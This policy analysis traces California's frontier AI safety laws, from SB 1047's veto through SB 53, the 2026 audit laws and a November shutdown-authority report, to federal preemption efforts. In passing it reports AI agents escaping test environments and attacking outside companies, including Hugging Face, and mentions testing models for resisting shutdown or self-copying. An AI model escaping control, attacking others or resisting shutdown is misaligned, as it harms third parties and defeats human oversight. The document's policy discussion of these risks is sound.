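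The Sacramento-first strategy assumes that California can enact a strong duty, meaning one that places an extra burden on developers. So far the Legislature has passed one frontier safety bill that clearly does this, and it never became law.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

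The version that reached Newsom had five main parts:

- Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The shutdown duty applied only to models the developer directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted, so a company that had published its weights didn't have to recall every copy.
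- The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one.
- From 2026, an independent auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year.
- Companies renting out large computing clusters had to find out who their customers were and whether they planned to train a covered model.
- The attorney general could sue. If a violation hurt people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of what the computing for the model had cost, and 30% for later violations.

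The duty of reasonable care was the most demanding part, because a court would decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Under SB 53, a developer that keeps the promises in its own framework has done most of what the law requires. The penalties were also much larger than SB 53's. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, a first violation could have cost $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

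Wiener had already softened the bill by then, amending it substantially in August 2024 on advice from industry, Bustamante reports in a legal bulletin of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The amendments removed the proposed regulator and the penalty for perjury. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, and made it harder for the attorney general to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the Legislature, would have taken over some of the regulator's role, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

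The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. After a summer of lobbying, Senate support fell to about 30 votes, but both houses still comfortably passed the amended version despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Legislature was willing to impose a strong duty over the industry's objections, but the governor vetoed the bill.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about where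 AI was heading.

Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially while Congress did nothing, and he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test for most of its duties, which takes it even further from small, specialized models. It doesn't treat high-risk uses differently either. Newsom could reply, correctly, that a badly aimed disclosure rule does less damage than a badly aimed duty of care. But that would mean he objected more to how much SB 1047 demanded than to which models it covered. The business lobby had the same complaint. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto and said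 the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024).

An organization drafting a new bill could answer Newsom's veto message with better thresholds, but a governor who thinks like him might still veto a bill that imposes a strong duty.

### The experts' report

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and the final version in June.

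The report takes no position on any bill. It sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", and recommends several tools:

- requirements to publish information about safety practices and testing before release;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- evaluation by third parties, with a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for the people who do it;
- a system for reporting harmful events after release;
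- thresholds that the state can revise as the technology changes.

The report also addressed Newsom's demand for evidence. Nobody had seen an AI catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 was meant to prevent, so requiring observed harm would have ruled out any law to prevent one. Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should include modeling, simulations and the history of other industries. This broader standard let Newsom support a law on catastrophic risk while calling it evidence-based.

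Wiener used this in his next bill, SB 53, which had begun in early 2025 as a proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. After the final report came out, he added safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. His office quoted the group's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025), he tailored the bill to win Newsom's support.

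But the report also narrowed what the second bill was likely to contain. None of the report's eight principles calls for a duty of care, a shutdown requirement or liability for harm. After Newsom's experts recommended transparency, it was harder for legislators who wanted more to claim expert backing.

### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. Any firm that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. The report mostly covers simple facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

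SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, reduces the risk, uses third parties to test its precautions, and handles a model that gets around oversight inside the company. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* calls this a "very light-touch approach", because the bill makes developers explain what they do but sets no standard for how well they do it.

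The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who notice a problem have to rely on older California law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangers that break no law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

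If the state lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, a developer that breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. Lehane (2025) had told Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that OpenAI wanted state law to defer to federal and international frameworks much more broadly.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Cut from SB 53 before it passed |
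|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Same computing threshold; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Revenue threshold of $100 million |
| Safety document | Write, publish and follow a protocol | Write, publish and follow a framework | Some of the required detail |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None | Never included |
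| Shutdown | Full shutdown capability before training | None | Never included |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Every year from 2030 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Some incidents that hadn't caused harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Contractors |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, for harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $10 million |
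| Changing who is covered | State agency, with the board's approval | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Attorney general's power to do it by regulation |
| Computing providers | Must identify large customers | None | Never included |

### What legislators cut, and for whom

The Assembly committee says legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Some of those cuts matter more than the loss of audits, which wouldn't have started until 2030.

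One change took away the attorney general's power to redefine by regulation which developers the law covers. If companies learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the Department of Technology can recommend a lower threshold, but the Legislature would have to pass another bill and the governor would have to sign it.

The final bill also dropped a requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risk from models they use only inside the company. Developers instead send the state a confidential summary, so outside researchers can't compare what different companies say about the systems they use to build their next models.

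Developers also got a new defense against claims that they had misled the public about risk. A false statement doesn't count as a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Finally, the bill now stops California's cities and counties from passing their own frontier AI rules.

These concessions didn't win over the main industry groups. A week after the last amendments, the committee still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted further changes. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate gave final approval on September 13 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

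SB 53 imposes fairly weak duties. Wiener's office said it "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety testing and protocols that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised. It did add some requirements that developers were not already meeting for California, such as confidential reports on internal use and a legal duty to report incidents, and it made broken promises punishable. These additions are useful, but together they would cost a company with billions in revenue very little.

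### The audit laws of 2026

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the outside bodies that check AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covers independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers AI auditors more generally. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, but also "a voluntary flexible framework".

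The laws do compel some people to act, though not developers:

- The Government Operations Agency must write criteria and procedures for designating independent verification organizations by January 1, 2028. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says the agency must consider each applicant's expertise and independence.
- A designated organization must report to the agency and the Legislature every year on its methods and any changes in its funding. Developers may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what it finds.
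- From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by AB 1405 without joining a public registry. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and give each client a signed report, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to operate in California. A frontier developer can therefore ignore both laws unless it wants an audit or another law requires one.

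The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given a developer whose model had been certified a legal presumption in its favor if someone sued over harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. This gave companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it also risked protecting a careless developer that had found a lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so developers have little incentive to hire a verifier and aren't required to.

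The bill also lost its standards. As late as July 2026, it would have created a seven-member state commission to write a minimum standard for AI systems and a more advanced one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every field that uses AI. Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 53, wanted the Legislature to appoint some of the members, and McNerney agreed. The signed text contains no commission, although Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that the law creates one. The Senate passed the earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0.

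McNerney's claim that SB 813 carries out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's experts is only partly right. The experts recommended third-party evaluation, but they also wanted legal protection for evaluators, which SB 813 doesn't provide.

AB 1405 had a similar history. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that it stalled in a committee in August 2025. It came back the following year with its start date moved from 2027 to 2029. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking such a job during the audit.

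Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI followed a few hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo. TechNet had opposed SB 813 in July, arguing that it would add to a patchwork of state frameworks.

There is a decent argument for building this system before requiring anyone to use it. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures or rules of professional conduct. The Assembly committee concluded that this, more than a lack of interest, was why California had never enacted an audit requirement. A legislature that now wants frontier audits at least has a process for deciding who is qualified. But an audit requirement that passed in 2027 and took effect in January 2028 would precede the registry's required opening by a year.

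### A ratchet, or only what developers accept

Advocates can read this record as showing that each law makes the next one easier to pass, or that only the duties leading developers accept become law. How much a safety organization should expect from another few years in Sacramento depends on which reading is right.

OpenAI's change of position is the best evidence for a ratchet. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), and Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI did not endorse it. A year later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law by having developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. By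 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, counted SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, which doesn't match the 2025 reporting.

Anthropic's position has also changed. In March 2024 it expected some form of third-party testing to become mandatory eventually, but thought nobody yet knew what the tests should be. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing of frontier models by outside experts, with power to block the release of any that failed, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two audit laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

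But this is a ratchet only if the earlier laws helped cause the later ones, and events explain much of it equally well. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 only after its models had attacked Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lehane says the company reconsidered some of the 2026 bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. Neither reason concerns how SB 53 worked in practice. The law probably helped in a smaller way, since it's easier to ask for an extra section in an existing statute than for a new statute.

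The provisions Sacramento has dropped support the view that it filters AI bills. No California law has revived SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement or customer checks. Audit requirements have failed repeatedly. According to the Assembly committee, legislators removed them from SB 53, a bill on bias in health care and a law on companion chatbots, and Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill for children, an earlier version of which had included them. SB 813 gained support as its contents shrank.

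OpenAI's requests also fit this pattern. The monitoring it wants California to require resembles monitoring it says it has already introduced, including universal monitoring of its Astra model. Such a rule would change little at OpenAI, though it could still be worth having because it would bind competitors that do less and stop OpenAI from quietly dropping the practice. Months before the Hugging Face attack, Lehane described a plan to get large states to pass matching laws. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, described these as AI safety laws "that the industry can live with".

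Industry opposition doesn't always stop a bill, though. SB 53 became law even though several trade groups opposed it and only one leading developer supported it. Support from a developer isn't enough either, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the backing of Elon Musk, who owns xAI. The enacted laws all required little change from large developers, including any that had opposed them.

On the evidence to September 2026, the filter better explains what California's laws contain. The ratchet explains why developers now accept duties they resisted two years ago, which the filter does not. If incidents changed their minds, an organization gains by having a strong bill ready when the next one happens. It may also gain more by persuading one or two developers than by winning over another ten legislators, who were never the main obstacle. Neither kind of work has to happen in Sacramento. Illinois,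 for example, passed its audit duty with OpenAI and Anthropic in favor.

The obvious next test, a California law requiring frontier developers to undergo audits, would not settle the question, because such a law could pass under either reading. Anthropic wants mandatory testing. OpenAI would rather have Congress require independent assessments, but it has supported audits in Illinois and Massachusetts.

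A better test is a duty that most of the large developers publicly oppose when a legislator introduces it, such as SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or a requirement to publish the internal-use assessments that developers now send in confidence. Advocates should record the companies' positions at that point, because once a duty is law it is easy to claim that the industry could always have accepted it. If the duty reaches the governor's desk largely intact and he signs it, the filter reading is wrong. If it shrinks to something the companies already do, the ratchet looks doubtful.

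It is not yet clear whether California would keep its AI safety requirements if developers pushed to weaken them. SB 53 is less than a year old, and developers have spent part of that time asking for additions. The Legislature has not yet faced a year in which they wanted relief, such as a later opening date for the auditor registry or a weaker duty to follow their own frameworks.

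## How far the strategy depends on California politics

An organization that works only in Sacramento needs the governor's signature on almost everything it wants, because the Legislature hardly ever overrides a veto. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but by November 2026 he wanted lawmakers to pass several of its ideas within 30 days. That change helped safety organizations, but a governor whose position shifts so much in two years could also reverse it.

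### The September order

On September 18, Newsom gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including some measures from the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang noted. The agencies were to consider outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, an emergency "kill switch", and incident reporting that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

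The order placed no new duty on developers. It only asked experts to assess whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible and would work, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Newsom's order sped up the two audit laws he had signed nine days earlier. The Government Operations Agency now has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations, eight months less than SB 813 allowed, and until December 1 to finish the main work on the auditor registry. Both dates fall in Becerra's term. He could cancel the new deadlines with another order, but the deadlines in the statutes would remain.

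Newsom also reversed himself on AI in the workplace that month. In October 2025 he had vetoed SB 7, which limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Legislators then revised the bill to let employers notify workers after using such a system instead of before, but kept its core, according to the National Law Review's *California’s AI-in-the-Workplace Legislative Blitz*. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Newsom signed the new version, SB 947, on September 30 over the California Chamber of Commerce's opposition.

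SB 53 had also been a softer bill that followed a veto. The September order, by contrast, brought back ideas that legislators had left out to get Newsom's signature.

### The November report

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, runs to 85 pages and deals only with catastrophic risk. Its main recommendations are:

- **Standards and testing.** The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings.
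- **Incident reports.** Developers would have 48 hours to report most critical incidents instead of 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.
- **Emergency shutdown.** State officials could order a developer to stop a model.
- **Automated AI research.** Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the practice if it became dangerous enough.

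The report also proposes ways to make auditors more independent. Rif Saurous of the testing non-profit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. According to CalMatters, the state could revoke a verifier's license, and the report suggests that officials might assign evaluations themselves.

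According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a shutdown only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

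Developers would have to work out in advance with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent testers would check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to another server. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the proposal's authors concede it would be hard to disable models already running on outside servers.

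On shutdowns, the report goes further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to switch off their models but didn't let a state official order it directly. But the published summaries don't mention reviving SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the report included a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America. That overstates the proposal, which would give the state standby authority to act once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session quotes this line from the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

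Someone in state government would have to decide to use these powers, and that person would probably answer to the governor. A governor who worried about driving companies away could leave the shutdown power unused without repealing anything. A fixed duty, such as the 48-hour deadline, depends less on who holds office, because a developer that misses it has broken the law. An organization worried about relying on one politician should put more effort into fixed duties, or ask for a rule that triggers the cap automatically.

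### The attempt to pass it before January

Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If he couldn't finish the job, he expected the next administration to do so "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

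Several groups wanted Newsom to move quickly. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute urged him to call a special session or use his existing powers. Jay Shooster, who runs Citizen Safe AI, said Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations became law. AI Special Session asked supporters to make three phone calls to officials.

Newsom said he would call a session if legislative leaders were willing. That condition was sensible, because the Legislature could have met and passed nothing, and he had just lost a fight with it. In August he failed to get what CalMatters' *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped in the last days* (2026) calls his final major deal with the Legislature, which would have reduced what utilities pay when their equipment starts wildfires. He told the Sacramento Press Club he was one or two votes short in the Senate.

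On December 1, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week "amplifying" the new bills, a step he could take alone, according to Wolffe (2026), *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. The order was meant to let agencies start the administrative work before the bills passed. By then Newsom was crediting four unnamed lawmakers with drafting the bills. As of December 2 he had not issued the order or called a special session, and lawmakers could not introduce the bills until December 7.

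The order could still save time. If agencies draft forms and hire engineers in the winter, a law passed in the spring could start working sooner. But an executive order can't give officials the power to shut down a company's model if no statute does.

### What Becerra has committed to

Becerra has promised to "move quickly with the Legislature" on safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said companies shouldn't grade their own safety. During his campaign he also supported funding CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Under the November report's proposal, a surcharge on auditors' fees would cover part of the cluster's cost.

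That is a strong public commitment for a governor who hasn't taken office, and abandoning it in his first year would be embarrassing. But his list omits the cap on automated AI research, probably the recommendation that would cost developers the most. His spokesperson didn't immediately respond when Wolffe asked for comment on Newsom's plans.

Chris Micheli, the legislative expert, expects lawmakers to speed up the bills if Becerra, the new governor, asks them to, and otherwise to let them go through the ordinary session, KALW reported. The bills' timing therefore probably depends heavily on one governor, who can also veto them.

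Becerra's first budget proposal, due by January 10, will be an early sign of whether he means to regulate frontier developers. To do so, he'll need to fund staff who can evaluate safety frameworks and test results. A budget without that money would be a worse sign than a slow start on the bills.

### What moved Newsom

Kuang attributes Newsom's change to growing public alarm after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. The timing partly supports this, since Newsom turned to loss of control only after models had escaped. His executive orders on AI in March and May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, dealt with state contracts (EIN Presswire, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*) and jobs (EIN Presswire, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*).

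The attack alone doesn't seem to have been enough to make Newsom act. OpenAI disclosed its role in July, and the Legislature sat until August 31. Newsom, who is known for last-minute deals, spent the end of that session seeking one on wildfires. He ordered the kill switch study in mid-September. By then, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Several other industry leaders had endorsed Amodei's call.

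By then regulating was also politically easier. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but was now asking for additions to SB 53, and Anthropic wrote to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to a Politico report cited in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

Public opinion is harder to separate from the incidents, because they helped shape it. But some of the public pressure had little to do with rogue models. In August, Assemblyman Josh Lowenthal spoke of "a heightened level of tech anxiety" about social media, data centers and jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reigning In Big Tech* (2026).

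Advocates had been asking for audits and shutdown capability since 2024 without persuading Newsom, so advocacy can't easily explain why he acted when he did. But it may explain why he moved toward these measures, since SB 1047 had already put a kill switch and outside audits on the agenda when he wanted to act, and agencies could report on them in two months.

Newsom is widely expected to run for president. He released the November report in Washington, D.C., rather than Sacramento, and attacked Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. But people already saw him as a likely candidate when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so ambition alone doesn't explain the change unless voters' or the industry's views had shifted since then. He is also leaving office, so Becerra will have to deal with any problems if the new rules reduce tax revenue or prove hard to enforce.

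The escapes probably made the danger believable, and the companies' own calls for restraint probably made it politically safe for a governor to act. Nobody outside Newsom's office can say how much each contributed. Other officials with different ambitions, including Alabama's attorney general, also acted, which suggests that the events mattered more than Newsom's plans.

Newsom could shift his position again if those conditions changed, and so could Becerra. A year without serious incidents would weaken public pressure, and developers might withdraw their support once they saw the text of a cap on research. Advocates therefore have good reason to get duties into statute while support is high. Opponents would then need a majority of both houses and a willing governor to remove them.

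### An industry that helps pay for the state

California's finances give any governor a reason to be careful about regulating AI. Newsom has described a "constant tension" between protecting the public and not holding back an industry whose growth brings the state important revenue. His office said in its March release that the Bay Area received 51% of US AI start-up funding on the financial platform Carta from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, compared with 11% for all of New York State.

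California taxes capital gains as ordinary income, so it collects a lot when technology workers sell valuable shares. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in September 2026. If its employees sell shares while Becerra is governor, his budget will benefit, and a rule that lowered the company's value would reduce that revenue. Revenue in Utah and Illinois depends much less on one company's share price.

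The industry can also spend on elections. In August 2025 Meta set up a political committee for California's state races, to which it gave $20 million. Leading the Future, a national group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started the same month with more than $100 million in commitments. On the other side, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

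Much of that money was for races outside California, and a pledge doesn't show what a group eventually spent. But the largest of these gifts to the safety side came from Anthropic, a frontier developer. Candidates who rely on such money may find it easier to support duties that Anthropic accepts, such as mandatory testing, than duties it opposes.

### Sponsors after Wiener

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is leaving Sacramento. He won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress even though she had endorsed his opponent, San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). He led by 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted, KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported, and Chan expected the final margin to be narrower.

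The result shows little more than that writing two frontier AI bills didn't stop a politician from winning in the industry's home city. Chan was a progressive backed by organized labor, not a candidate of the technology companies, and Chan and the winner disagreed about many things besides AI.

In 2024, losing Wiener would have been a serious setback, because he was the main legislator working on catastrophic risk. Others have since taken up the subject. In June 2026, before the summer's incidents and well before Wiener's election, Senator Jerry McNerney was already promoting his bill on independent assessments as a pair with AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (Webster 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*).

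McNerney is planning a bill on evaluations, and on October 20 Senator Josh Becker announced one on the pace of AI development. A week later, at an Assembly hearing on how SB 53 was working, Bauer-Kahan promised that lawmakers would propose a comprehensive package as a caucus. She chairs the committee that held the hearing, so she has some control over which bills survive.

None of the new sponsors has yet carried a strong frontier bill through a summer of lobbying. Wiener did that once, but Newsom vetoed the bill, and Wiener came back with one that Newsom signed. A safety organization will have to spend staff time helping the new sponsors learn which amendments would gut a bill.

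Wiener has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress, so advocates who know him gain an experienced ally there. This mainly benefits organizations that also work in Washington.

Frontier AI policy in California also depends on a small group of people, and the companies can hire them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, was one of the three experts who advised Newsom after the 2024 veto. By November 2026 he was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and he welcomed the new report on the company's behalf. There is nothing improper in his taking the job or speaking for the company.

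### Going to the voters instead

In February 2026 the state prepared an official summary of a ballot initiative that would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. According to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), companies would have had to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding what their systems could do. The Legislative Analyst's Office said the commission could also have delayed some expansions and issued emergency orders to prevent catastrophe.

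That would have been a far stronger law than SB 53. By November, California still had no such commission or power to shut down a model.

The initiative also had a loophole that matters to anyone drafting another. According to the Attorney General of California's copy of the text, it covered only companies with their main research site in the state or at least 100 people working on frontier AI there. A company could have escaped the law by moving its main research site and most of those people to Nevada, and still sold to Californians, whereas SB 53's definitions don't let a company escape the law this way.

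In California, the Legislature generally can't amend an initiative without another public vote unless the initiative allows it. This would make it hard for lobbyists to weaken a strong measure, but equally hard for advocates to fix mistakes in it. Because AI changes quickly, an initiative should let lawmakers strengthen its rules. The next statewide general election isn't until November 2028, so a ballot campaign makes more sense as a threat to a reluctant governor than as the main plan.

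### Whether California has made the issue partisan

Newsom has tied California's AI policy to his quarrel with Trump. The press release for the March order, headed "As Trump rolls back protections", said congressional Republicans had proved incapable of passing even basic AI protections. In November he accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". If Newsom runs in 2028, Republicans in other states may be reluctant to support anything that looks like his program.

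So far there is little sign of this among voters. In the Annenberg survey, 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, against 65% of all Americans. If about a third of respondents were Republicans, the figure for everyone else would be roughly 71%. That is a real gap, but a majority of both groups held this view. However, the survey had no question about California. A pollster could test the effect of the California label by describing the same law to two groups of Republicans, telling one that it came from California and the other that it came from Texas.

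Votes in Sacramento are further evidence of this. Democrats held 30 of the 40 Senate seats in the 2025–26 session, so when the Senate passed SB 813 by 37 to 0, at least seven Republicans voted for it. The first version of SB 53 also passed by 37 to 0, but after Wiener added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, the final vote was 29 to 8. Republicans probably cast most of the eight votes against it. If so, they were objecting to what the bill required, since both versions were California bills by the same Democrat.

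Republicans elsewhere have also sponsored similar bills, including eleven legislators in Illinois and Doug Fiefia in Utah. The White House opposed Fiefia's bill as firmly as it opposes California's laws, so its objection can't be only to California.

The Trump administration and the states are more clearly divided than Republican and Democratic voters. A presidential campaign could change that, because many voters take their view of an unfamiliar issue from the politicians they already support. An organization can reduce this risk by keeping its bills separate from Newsom's campaign. A Republican legislator in Ohio who wants the duties in SB 53 could start from Fiefia's text without mentioning California.

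## Whether California's lead provokes federal preemption

A strong California law could do harm if it provoked Congress into overriding every state's AI laws. This objection depends on whether federal preemption would have been less likely or milder if California had done less on frontier safety. If so, it is a serious objection to the Sacramento-first strategy, because New York and Illinois could lose their laws as a result of California's actions.

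The Trump administration and its allies in Congress want to stop states from regulating AI, but that does not show that California's lead provoked them. Their reasons could be hiring algorithms, chatbots or deepfakes, in which case they would have attempted preemption even if California had passed nothing on frontier models.

### Five federal attempts

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The clause, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without setting a federal standard in place of those laws. Obernolte defended the moratorium at a hearing the following week, saying he would "love to see this be months, not years" but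 wanted to push everyone to negotiate, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*. Trahan, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act with him, called the moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry".

In the Senate, provisions of a budget bill have to concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore attached the moratorium to a new $500 million AI program that states could choose to join, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* explains. At the end of June, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten it from ten years to five. They also exempted some laws protecting children, artists and workers, according to Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025). The deal collapsed after about a day, Blackburn forced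 a vote, and on July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1.

That tally exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Only one senator voted to keep it, so the 99 who voted to remove it must have included nearly all of its supporters, who presumably saw that it had lost.

The second attempt began on November 17, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump endorsed the idea the next day. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it a "poison pill". Congress left the ban out of the bill.

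Trump then acted alone. He signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, and the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the full text. It gives federal officials several tasks:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list lose part of their federal broadband grants, namely the money for purposes other than building networks.
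- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
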